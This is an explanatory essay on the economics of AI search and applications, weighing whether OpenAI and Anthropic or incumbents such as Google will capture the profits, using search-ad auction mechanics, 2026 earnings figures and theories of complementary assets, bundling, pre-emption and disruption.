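# Will a New Firm Dominate AI Search and Applications, or Will Incumbents Capture the Gains?

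## How search and advertising make money, and where the contest stands

A web search engine finds pages that match a user's words and ranks them by likely usefulness. Google has led the market since the early 2000s, and about half of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, comes from search and the advertising around it. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have also been able to look things up by asking a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. In AI search, the service retrieves web pages and a language model writes an answer from them. Google now offers this through AI Overviews, which are generated answers above the ordinary results, and AI Mode, which turns a search into a conversation.

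The same kind of model runs inside coding tools, office software and customer service, and young firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sell it for billions of dollars. Incumbents are firms that already lead a market when a new technology arrives. The main ones in AI are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple. The main challengers, firms trying to take an incumbent's users or revenue, are OpenAI, Anthropic and the search start-up Perplexity. Investors and economists disagree about which of these companies will earn the profits, and much of the disagreement is about how search makes money.

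### How a search business earns

Searching is free, and search engines earn nothing on many searches. Few firms would pay to reach someone looking up the date of a battle, because that person has nothing to buy. But someone who searches for "pizza delivery" is about to spend money, so nearby restaurants will pay to appear at the top of the page. Google sells those places by auction, with a new auction for every search.

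Google's guide for advertisers, *The ad auction*, uses the pizza search as its example. Before any search, each advertiser has chosen its keywords and a bid, the most it will pay for one click. When the search comes in, the system collects every ad whose keywords match the phrase closely enough and removes those that cannot run, such as ads aimed at another country. It gives each remaining ad a score, Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the context of the search and several other factors. Ads that score too low do not appear, and the rest appear in order of score.

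An advertiser pays only when somebody clicks, and usually pays less than its bid. In an older guide, written when the system was called AdWords, Google put the price at about a cent more than the advertiser needs to stay ahead of the one below. If two pizzerias have ads of equal quality and bid $3 and $2, the higher bidder gets the top place and pays about $2.01 a click. It would pay the same if it raised its bid to $5.

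The price also depends on ad quality. In a simplified version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by a quality mark. If the $3 bidder has a mark of 6 and the $2 bidder has a mark of 8, the $3 bidder still wins, by 18 to 16, but pays only about $2.67, the bid needed to stay above 16. Real scores have more inputs, and Google warns that an advertiser whose ad ranks far ahead of its nearest rival may pay extra for the greater certainty of winning. In every version the price depends on competition among advertisers, so a search engine with only one pizzeria as a customer would collect very little for the same search.

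A search engine also has to attract searches. Most phones and browsers come with a default search engine, which runs unless the user changes the setting, and Google pays for that position. It gives Apple, Samsung and other firms a share of the advertising revenue from searches on the device or browser, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults*. Quimbee's *United States v. Google LLC*, a summary of the antitrust case over these contracts, puts the total for 2021 at more than $26 billion. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024, and in September 2025 he barred it from making such contracts exclusive but still allowed it to pay for defaults. In advertising, he found a monopoly only in the text ads on search pages, because Amazon, Walmart and other retailers sell ads tied to searches on their own sites.

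Alphabet reports its payments for default placement as part of its traffic acquisition costs. Those costs were $14.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about 20% of its $74.2 billion in advertising revenue (Alphabet, 2025). The total also includes payments to other websites that carry Google's ads, so the default payments alone were lower.

### Why revenue per query matters more than queries

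A search service's ad revenue is the number of queries times the share of queries that show ads, times the rate at which people click on those ads, times the price of a click. Dividing that revenue by the number of queries gives revenue per query.

Suppose one service handles 1,000 queries, many of them about insurance, hotels and shoes. It shows ads on 200 of the queries, and one in ten of those leads to an ad click. At $2 a click, the 20 clicks bring in $40, or 4 cents a query. A rival handles 2,000 queries, mostly about homework and recipes, and shows ads on only 100. At the same click rate and price, it earns $20, or 1 cent a query. A chatbot could therefore overtake Google in number of queries and remain a much smaller advertising business, and Google could lose many unprofitable queries without much harm to its revenue.

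Generated answers can raise or lower advertising income. If an answer at the top of the page satisfies people and clicks at the busier advertising service fall from 20 to 15, its income drops to $30. To get back to $40, it would need a third more queries or a click price of about $2.67. If longer and more precise questions let it show useful ads where it previously could not, its income rises.

The same arithmetic fits Alphabet's results for July to September 2026. Citing the company's quarterly filing, the trade journalist Luis Rijo reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) that paid clicks on Google's own properties rose 8% from a year earlier and the average cost per click rose 4%. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 12%, which matches the growth in what Alphabet calls "Search and other" revenue. The match is approximate because Alphabet's count of paid clicks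 also includes Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks grew 11% and prices rose by the same 4%, so the slower revenue growth in the third quarter came from clicks. Yet Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to the Associated Press report *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). If queries grew by more than 12%, Google earned less on the average query than it had a year before.

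### The layers of the AI industry

Search is only one of the ways AI makes money. The AI industry has four layers. Chip designers such as Nvidia supply the processors. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, put the processors in data centres and rent out computing power. In the model layer, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models. In the application layer, firms sell products that run on those models, from ChatGPT and AI Mode to coding assistants and software for lawyers.

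Google has its own TPU processors, a cloud business, the Gemini models, and applications such as AI Mode. On the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, its chief executive reported a cloud order backlog of $514 billion and more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode (Pichai, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell applications, but they buy most of their computing from others.

Firms in different layers also own stakes in one another. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $74.2 billion on paper in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. By June, that valuation had reached $965 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon also sells Claude to business customers through its Bedrock service. When one of those customers pays for Claude, Amazon takes a cut, Anthropic spends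 part of the rest on Amazon's data centres, and the value of Amazon's stake rises if Anthropic prospers. An incumbent can therefore lose the contest for users in one layer and still earn a good deal from the winner in another.

Wide use of AI is thus a poor guide to profit from it. Value capture is the part of a technology's gain that a firm keeps as profit after competition lowers its prices and suppliers raise its costs. Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, shows how far use can run ahead of value capture. The app passed 1 billion monthly users in the autumn of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, found no figures for its revenue, paying subscribers or daily use in Alphabet's earnings documents. Pichai described Google's approach to AI in search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". Every generated answer also takes computing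 power. Pichai said in July that the cost of an AI Mode response was at its lowest since launch, but did not give the figure.

Google's cloud business has gone much further in turning AI into profit. Its operating income rose from $3.59 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.12 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Demand came largely from companies buying AI computing and tools.

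### The position in late 2026

The table covers July to September 2026, the latest full quarter. Alphabet's revenue comes from its published results. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), a report on the technology site The Next Web. OpenAI gave its user count in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September.

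| Business | Revenue | Growth | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, all businesses | $127.58 billion | 25% in a year | |
| Google Search and other | $63.35 billion | 12% in a year | |
| Google Cloud | $30.71 billion | 103% in a year | |
| Gemini app | not published | | 1 billion a month |
| OpenAI | about $10 billion | nearly 50% in a quarter | 1.2 billion a week |
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | about 47% in a quarter | |

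Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading despite a strong third quarter, and much of the worry was about search. Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*), 17% in the second and 12% in the third. David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told the Associated Press that "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating". Compared with the third quarter of 2025, the "Search and other" segment brought in $6.8 billion more and Google Cloud $15.6 billion more. Most of Alphabet's growth now comes from selling AI and computing to businesses, but search still brings in twice as much revenue as the company's next-largest source.

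OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year. The company is private and does not publish accounts, so the figure comes from people who knew what it had told investors. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its models, and has recently begun to sell advertising. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, steep price cuts and a push into AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for customers.

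Anthropic disclosed its revenue on 2 November in the filing for its stock market listing, which Dina expected in the middle of the month. Its sales grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Working back from those rates gives revenue of less than $5 billion in the first quarter and nearly $17 billion in the third. Few companies of that size have grown so fast. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers, though, so its growth is evidence about applications but only weak evidence about search.

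OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion, well under half of Google's "Search and other" revenue. A closer comparison is difficult because the companies differ in what they count as revenue.

Much of the press coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic uses the run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a growing firm, this is more than it has earned over the past year, and faster growth widens the gap. A firm whose monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 million in January to $12 million in December earns $78 million in the year, but its December run rate is $144 million. OpenAI ended September with a run rate of about $50 billion, although four times its third-quarter revenue is only $40 billion. It expected actual revenue of about $35 billion for the whole of 2026, half of the $70 billion run rate it hoped to reach by December, according to 董 (2026) in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*,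 a Chinese account of reporting by Bloomberg. Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion, while its run rate stood above $9 billion. Run rates still help in tracking one firm's growth over time. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, use them that way for the research group Epoch AI, finding that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

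Even that total combines figures that aren't comparable, because the two companies count sales through partners differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and OpenAI reports $80 for the same sale, with the same profit. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. In September 2026, news outlets put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion because OpenAI had given investors a figure calculated with a method similar to Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's own method, the figure was $50 billion. 董 reports that investors who tried to convert one company's figures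 to the other's method concluded that they lacked the information to do so accurately. Anthropic may well still rank ahead for the third quarter after a conversion, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

User counts have a similar problem. Anyone who opens a product at least once in a week counts as both a weekly and a monthly user, so a product's monthly figure is at least as large as its weekly one. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users therefore imply a larger monthly audience than the billion monthly users Alphabet reported for the Gemini app, though by an unknown margin. Both figures count somebody who asks one question the same as somebody who works with the assistant all day. Many people also use several of these services and are counted in each company's total.

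### Three views of the outcome

A challenger displaces an incumbent when it takes most of the market's users or revenue from it. Winning a share of the market's growth isn't enough. Suppose a market grows from $100 to $200, the incumbent's revenue rises from $90 to $130, and a challenger earns $60. The incumbent's share has fallen from 90% to 65%, but it hasn't been displaced. It would have been if the challenger had earned $130 and the incumbent $60. By this measure, nobody has displaced Google in search, where its revenue is still rising by 12% a year. Displacement is harder to judge in applications because some markets, such as AI coding agents, are new and had no incumbent.

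Forecasts fall into three groups. In the first, the incumbents capture the gains because they already have the users, defaults, advertisers and data centres, and can add AI to products that people open every day. In the second, a new firm becomes dominant, with OpenAI or Anthropic displacing Google as Google displaced the search engines of the 1990s. In the third, no firm dominates. Rival models become near substitutes, customers switch freely or use several at once, and competition passes most of the gain to them through lower prices.

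## The case that established firms will capture the gains

The forecast that incumbents will capture the gains from AI starts from the old economic puzzle of why inventors often earn little from their inventions. In the early 1970s the British company EMI introduced the first CT scanner, which builds cross-section images of the body from X-rays, and its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Within about eight years of the launch, EMI had left the scanner business, and General Electric was among the firms that had taken it over.

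### Complementary assets

The economist David Teece (1986) set out to explain cases such as EMI's scanner in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*. Rivals could study the machine and build their own, so the invention alone didn't protect EMI for long. Hospitals also needed training, repairs and a supplier they trusted, and General Electric already had the sales and service staff to provide them. Teece called such things complementary assets, meaning what a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it. When an invention is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that rivals can't easily buy or build.

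In AI search, several firms can now produce a good written answer to a question, but far fewer have billions of people already searching with them or advertisers already bidding for those people's attention. Google has both, along with default contracts and records of what users click. By Teece's reasoning, a firm with only a good chatbot is in a position like EMI's with its scanner, and Google is in one like General Electric's.

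In 2024 the business school professors Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied the framework to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They first asked whether firms could keep the technology to themselves. Patents offered little protection, and a leak showed the limits of secrecy. Early in 2023 Meta began giving researchers access to its language model Llama. About a week later someone posted the model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Outside developers produced a string of improved versions within a month. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama.

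But the leak did little to slow the adoption of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and his co-authors concluded that six complementary assets would protect the leading firms: computing power for training, the systems that deliver answers to users, safety procedures, performance tests, private training data, and feedback from a large user base. Some of these are expensive; Meta's plan to install 350,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024 implied spending about $10 billion on the chips alone. The owner of a web browser or messaging app could also make its own model the default and use a person's location or browsing history to improve the answers. They argued that a few firms would probably control the models and newcomers would be confined to the application layer, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google for access to smartphones.

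The forecast has been partly right so far. Few firms train the strongest models, as predicted, but they include OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented the computing power they lacked. A rival can compete without owning an asset if the owner is willing to rent it out, though the owner still collects the rent.

Azoulay and colleagues wrote that if the decisive assets were not yet visible, the industry would still end up with a few dominant firms, but these might be new ones, including some that nobody had founded yet. The economist Joshua Gans built a reply on that possibility, though he is sympathetic to their framework and has written a book arguing that complementary assets make incumbents less vulnerable than people think. In the 1990s, he and many others expected the telephone companies to dominate the internet because they owned the lines into people's homes. Regulators worked hard to open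 up those lines, but by the time they succeeded, people no longer saw the telephone companies as the winners. The main winner was Google, which didn't exist when people began worrying about the telephone companies. It had solved the internet's biggest problem, which was finding things.

Gans admits that he doesn't know what AI's biggest problem is, so his reply doesn't point to a different winner. It does show that the framework is hard to use for forecasting. Analysts can usually name the decisive asset once the contest is over, but a careful analyst in 1995 could easily have named the wrong asset.

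### Adding the rival's product to the bundle

An incumbent can also enter a rival's market by adding the rival's function to its own bundle and selling it to the users they share. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) describes this strategy. In 1998 RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for software that streams audio and video. It gave its player away and charged media companies for the server software. Microsoft added its own player to Windows and its own server software to the version of Windows that companies ran, both at no extra charge. Microsoft's software was not much better than Real's, but most of Real's users already had Windows, and Real quickly lost its market.

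A price cut is a poor defence against bundling. Suppose people value products A and T independently, each at anything from $0 to $100. Each product has a single seller, which charges $50 and sells to half the public. The seller of A then stops selling it alone and offers it with a copy of T for $100, the sum of the old prices. Somebody who values A at $80 and T at $90 gains $70 by buying the bundle, but only $40 by buying the original T alone. To win that person back, the seller of T would have to cut its price from $50 to below $20. Everyone who values A at more than $50 prefers the bundle, so the seller of T loses half its customers to a copy that is no better and no cheaper. If the product also becomes less useful as people leave, more of them will leave.

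Google did much the same in search by putting AI Overviews at the top of a page people already used, so they saw generated answers without installing or choosing anything. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, and by July Google had combined them with AI Mode in a single search experience (Pichai). *Platform Envelopment* defines weak substitutes as products that serve the same broad purpose in different ways, as a search engine and a chatbot do. Bundling such products works best when one firm can make both much more cheaply than two firms could. Google can, because its generated answers draw on the web index, data centres and advertisers it already had.

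The comparison with Microsoft has a weak point, though. In the worked example, people abandon T because they don't want to pay for the same thing twice. ChatGPT has a free version, so people who like it can use it alongside Google at no extra cost. Real's player was free too, but Real depended on sales of its server software, and Microsoft was giving its own away. OpenAI earns most of its money from subscribers and businesses, and an AI Overview is a poor replacement for what they buy. OpenAI can also use the same tactic, as it did when it added web search to ChatGPT in 2024.

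The paper's examples suggest that envelopment seldom destroys its target. Its 2010 revision lists 42 attempts. In 30 of them, the attacker gained a foothold and the target kept its position. In four, including Microsoft's attacks on Real and the browser maker Netscape, the attacker largely or fully displaced the target. The other eight failed or were going badly, and five of those were Google's, including its social network Orkut against Facebook and Google Video against YouTube. Eisenmann and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate their theory rather than to measure the odds, and some verdicts are out of date. For example, the list has Internet Explorer holding its position against Google's Chrome browser, which later overtook it. Still, both products usually survived. That may be enough for Google, which can capture most of the gains from AI search without destroying ChatGPT if its own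 users stay.

### Paying to keep a rival out

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed why an incumbent that wants to keep a rival out of its market might pay more than the rival would for the technology needed to enter.

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and a new patented technology would allow one competitor to enter. After entry each firm would earn 40, for a combined profit of only 80, because competition lowers prices. The patent is worth 40 to the entrant, which earns nothing without it, and 60 to the monopolist, which earns 100 if it gets the patent and 40 if it doesn't. The monopolist can therefore bid 41, win, and keep 59, which is more than the 40 it would earn against a competitor. It would pay this even if it never used the technology. The same holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together.

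Gilbert and Newbery concluded that a monopolist could win the race for a patent even if it was worse at research than its rivals. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that this implicitly assumes nobody can sell the patent afterwards. If the entrant can sell, it can do better than the 40 it would earn by competing, because the monopolist will pay up to 60 to keep its monopoly. If they agree on 50, winning the race is worth 50 to the entrant and also 50 to the monopolist, which avoids having to buy the patent. With equal prizes, the firm that is better at research wins. The monopoly still survives, but the inventor takes a large part of the gain.

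Gilbert and Newbery's model also assumes a predictable race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a later paper, points out that in it even a tiny advantage lets the leading firm shut out its rivals. AI research is much less predictable, and no single patent controls it. If two entrants held separate technologies, the monopolist would have to pay at least 40 for each, or 80 in all, to protect 60 in profit, and would do better to let them enter.

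Google's history fits the model badly. Its researchers created the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017 for anyone to use, so by the time ChatGPT appeared there was no single technology left to buy. A monopolist also gains less than an outsider from an innovation that replaces its own profits, which gives it a reason to move slowly. The model does help explain why incumbents spend so heavily on AI and several of them own stakes in the labs that compete with them.

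### From one code red to the next

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and was moving teams onto AI products. The first results were poor. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 with a promotion that contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. When Google's AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, one of them recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

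Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews and high test scores, and by then the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. At the start of December, three years after Google's alarm, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red". He directed them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. That quarter, Google's search revenue grew 17% (Pichai, in *Q4 earnings call*).

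People who favour the incumbents can fairly cite this as an example of Teece's argument, because Google took about three years to match the invention and still had its users and advertisers when it did. But neither alarm was a good forecast, since Google's search revenue kept growing after 2022 and OpenAI's revenue kept growing after 2025. The reversal is better evidence that a lead in AI models can vanish quickly than that Google will win, because Google could lose its lead in the same way.

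### What Google and its sympathisers say now

On Google's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, executives said that AI features were adding searches rather than replacing them, and that commercial queries, the ones advertisers pay for, were growing as well, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. AI Mode then had 75 million daily users. In July 2026 Pichai called this "an expansionary moment" and said that search use had reached a record during the football World Cup. It is plausible that AI makes people search more, because people ask more questions when asking takes less effort.

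Query growth may overstate Google's gains, however. Pichai has also said that search now "feels more like an ongoing conversation", and in a conversation users make several queries for one task. Revenue is a stricter test, and in the third quarter of 2026 search revenue fell short of the roughly $65 billion that analysts had expected, according to trend.at's *Alphabet verfehlt Umsatzerwartungen deutlich* (2026). Executives acknowledged that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search, and Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% by the next day, a loss of nearly $500 billion in market value, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, judged that all but one of the causes Google gave for the slowdown were temporary. The revenue shortfall is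 the most serious problem for the incumbents' case, since Google could keep its users and still earn less from them.

Others who hold this view emphasize OpenAI's weaknesses more than Google's strengths. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the independent technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) argued in February that OpenAI had no unique technology or product and no clear lead, and that most of its very large number of users used it lightly. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has No Moat, No Tech Edge, No Lock-in*, 80% of its 800 to 900 million weekly users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in all of 2025, or under three a day, and only 5% paid. Evans thought light users could easily drift to Google or Meta, which can offer a similar assistant to people who already use their products.

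OpenAI's own explanation was a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them. Evans, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), called this explanation a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet clearly fit a need. He saw OpenAI's advertising as partly an answer to the problem. Ads would help cover the cost of users who don't pay, and would let OpenAI give them its most powerful and expensive models in the hope that they would use ChatGPT more.

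Light users may still be loyal, though. Someone who asks two questions a day may take both to ChatGPT out of habit and never consider an alternative, as many people have done with Google for twenty years. The fact that only one user in twenty pays doesn't settle much either, since nobody pays to search Google. The remaining 20% of ChatGPT's users, the heavier ones, already numbered at least 160 million. OpenAI's weekly audience has since grown by at least a third, so the people Evans thought might drift away have not yet left in large enough numbers to show in the total.

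## The case that a new dominant firm will emerge

Google's researchers had working chatbots before ChatGPT existed, but the company didn't offer one to the general public until 2023. People who expect AI to produce a new dominant firm think Google delayed because a good chatbot might damage its very profitable business. They argue that Google's money and talent could not remove this risk, and that OpenAI had no such business to protect.

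### What an incumbent has to lose

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist can have less to gain from a new technology than an outsider does, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a new technology will earn 120 a year for whoever holds it and will make the old product worthless. An outsider that gets it gains the full 120, while a monopolist already earning 100 from the old product gains only 20. If developing the technology costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the outsider will do so.

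Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit with the invention and its profit without it. Arrow's model and Gilbert and Newbery's pre-emption model make different assumptions about the profit without it. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its old product and would earn 120 with the invention. Arrow's monopolist is secure and still earns 100 if it does nothing, so the invention is worth only 20 to it. In the pre-emption model, a rival will certainly get the technology if the monopolist doesn't, and the monopolist will then earn nothing. Winning is therefore worth 120 to the monopolist, the same as to an outsider. If the old product can survive beside the new one, winning is worth more to the monopolist than to the outsider, because a monopoly earns more than two competitors do together.

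Firms doing research don't know when an invention will arrive, or whether it will. Jennifer Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that this uncertainty brings back the replacement effect. In a simplified one-year example, suppose each firm's research has a 30% chance of success, and a coin toss decides who gets the technology if both succeed. Seven times in ten the rival fails, and success adds 20 to the monopolist's profit or 120 to the outsider's. Three times in ten the rival succeeds too, and success gives either firm an even chance of 120 instead of nothing, which is worth 60. On average, success is worth 32 to the monopolist and 102 to the outsider, so the outsider will spend more on research and win more often. The two values would be Arrow's 20 and 120 if the rival had no chance of success, and both would be 60 if the rival were certain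 to succeed.

Reinganum's result depends on two assumptions that may not hold in AI. One is that the invention makes the old product worthless or nearly worthless. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025), summarising this literature, notes that pre-emption is strongest when the old product stays valuable. Ordinary search is still growing four years after ChatGPT. The other assumption is that past research gives a firm no head start. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that models of this type have no leader who could shut out rivals. An AI company that has trained one good model surely has some advantage in training the next.

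The replacement effect gives an established search engine less reason than a newcomer to offer written answers. Suppose the search engine earns 4 cents on an ordinary query but only 1 cent on a written answer, because fewer people click on ads. A newcomer gains 1 cent for every question it answers. The search engine loses 3 cents when it gives a written answer to someone who would have stayed, and gains 1 cent when it gives one to someone who would have left. Switching to written answers is profitable only if more than three-quarters of its users would have left. As long as the search engine expects to lose fewer than that, it earns more by waiting, and the newcomer can use the time to build an audience.

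Google acted well before that many people had left. It showed AI Overviews to billions of users and promoted AI Mode even though its executives say AI Mode earns less than ordinary search. The replacement effect therefore explains Google's caution before 2022 better than its conduct since. It still gives OpenAI an advantage, because all of OpenAI's advertising revenue is new, while Google's gain from ads in AI answers is reduced by any revenue those answers take from its older ads.

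### Disruption and its critics

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, thought that well-run incumbents lose because they listen to their best customers. His main evidence in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) came from computer disk drives. In the 1970s the leading firms sold 14-inch drives to the makers of mainframes, the large computers that big organisations used. New firms brought out 8-inch drives, which held much less data. Mainframe makers didn't want them, but the makers of smaller computers did. The 8-inch drives improved faster than mainframe users' needs grew, until they were good enough for mainframes too. Most makers of 14-inch drives had never sold an 8-inch one, and they lost their market.

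Christensen called an innovation disruptive if it starts out worse by the standards of the leader's customers, and so sells first to people the leader doesn't serve or doesn't mind losing, and then improves until it can win the leader's other customers. Incumbents usually win when an innovation is sustaining, meaning that it makes a product better for the customers a firm already has.

ChatGPT began much as Christensen would have expected. The 2022 version couldn't search the web, had almost no information about events after 2021 and often made up facts, so it was a poor substitute for a search engine. People used it for drafting, homework and programming. The rest of its history fits his theory less well. A disruptive product is usually cheaper to supply, but a written answer takes more computing than a page of links. Google's users also didn't tell it to stay away from chatbots, and its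 management declared a code red within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

Critics have challenged the evidence for Christensen's theory of disruption. The historian Jill Lepore argued in the New Yorker in 2014 that the winners in disk drives were the firms best at steady improvement, whether or not they were first with a new size. A year later, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 cases from Christensen's books and found that only seven met all four of the theory's main conditions. In 2007, Christensen expected the iPhone to fail because he saw it as a better phone, which the phone makers would match. He later said that it had disrupted the laptop. The theory's prediction for ChatGPT likewise depends on whether one calls it a better search engine or a new kind of product.

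### Entering from the side

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, offered an account that doesn't depend on the leader making a mistake. They studied thirty years of the computer industry and concluded that the important competition was between platforms rather than firms. Customers buy programs for a platform and train their staff to use it, and software firms write for the platform with the most customers. A rival that goes after the same customers has to be so much better that they will give up their programs and training, and each customer has reason to wait for the others to switch first.

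A platform for a new use doesn't meet this resistance because its customers have nothing to abandon. It can attract its own software and use its own revenue to improve. Once it is powerful enough to do the leader's work too, it enters the leader's market with users and developers already in place. Bresnahan and Greenstein called this indirect entry. Minicomputers and personal computers first served people whom mainframes didn't, and later took work from mainframes.

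Firms have entered search both by competing directly with Google and by starting with a different product. Microsoft launched Bing as a direct rival in 2009 and has remained a distant second. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by late 2023 without being a search engine. OpenAI added web search in 2024, when those users were already in the habit of asking ChatGPT questions, and later began selling ads.

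Advertisers are harder for OpenAI to win than users. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters can easily ask it about hotels too, but an advertiser's campaigns, budgets and years of results on Google don't carry over to ChatGPT. OpenAI has had no related market in which to build up advertisers first, so it has to win them directly, and that kind of entry usually fails. But its large audience gives advertisers a good reason to try it.

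### Running the old business and the new one together

An incumbent could, in principle, copy the newcomer by setting up a small separate unit and leaving it alone. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) explains why this often fails even in very well-managed firms. A large firm usually benefits from economies of scope, which come from using the same brand, sales staff or factories for several products. But some assets, such as a credit rating, belong to the whole firm however it is organised. When one small unit of the insurer AIG made ruinous losses in the financial crisis, every other division lost access to credit, including the profitable ones.

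A firm's reputation works in the same way, and it may not suit the new market. Suppose the old customers want reliability and the new ones want speed. If the new unit releases rough products quickly, the old customers start to doubt the whole firm. If it takes its time, it loses to start-ups. Each division's managers will fight to shape the reputation for their own market, and no pay scheme can make both sides care only about the firm as a whole. Bresnahan and colleagues call the resulting costs diseconomies of scope. Unlike the replacement effect, these costs can arise even when the new product takes no sales from the old one.

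IBM set up a separate unit for the personal computer, and Microsoft did the same for the web browser. Both did well at first, then put the old business in charge of the new one. Bresnahan and colleagues don't call this a blunder, since Microsoft was protecting the two largest profit streams ever created. They also describe the same firms entering other new markets without much conflict, as Microsoft did with games. Their two histories show how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

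Google has had this kind of problem with its reputation. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that the company must move "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would harm it more. The results page is a second shared asset. The people who sell ads want users to click, and they compete for the top of the page with the people who write the answers, who want users to leave satisfied.

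The separate Gemini app lets Google avoid some of this, and the company has moved quickly since 2022. But Bresnahan and colleagues would expect Google to move quickly while it faces a threat. Microsoft's top managers sided with the browser unit while Netscape was a threat, then gave control back to the Windows division once the threat had passed. On their account, the test for Google will come if ChatGPT no longer looks like a threat. Microsoft also kept its old markets while Google and others took the new ones, so diseconomies of scope can produce a new dominant firm without displacing the old one.

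### OpenAI's route through consumers and advertising

An OpenAI strategy document from late 2024, made public through the antitrust case against Google, described turning ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that would be a person's interface to the internet. If people went to ChatGPT first, websites, shops and advertisers would have to reach them through it, as they now do through Google.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, has spent years studying why such positions are so valuable. Before the internet, power often lay with firms that controlled supply. Online, reaching one more customer costs almost nothing, so power shifts to firms that gather demand. Thompson calls these firms Aggregators, and his leading examples are Google and Meta. In the podcast *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison on the Cheeky Pint*, Collison gives the example of Booking.com,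 which is much bigger than any hotel chain.

In his September 2026 essay *Apps, Agents, and Aggregation*, Thompson argued that AI agents are the biggest prize of this kind yet. He had asked Muse, Meta's new agent, to organise the recipes he had saved on Instagram, and in five minutes it built him a private app. People who work this way don't need to look for an app or a website, because the agent finds and operates whatever the task requires. The company that owns the agent would control both the software through which people do everything, as Microsoft did with Windows, and access to customers, as Facebook does. Thompson thinks that models are fairly easy to replace but agents aren't, because an agent works better the more it knows about its user and the more accounts it can access. He expects most people to have only one agent.

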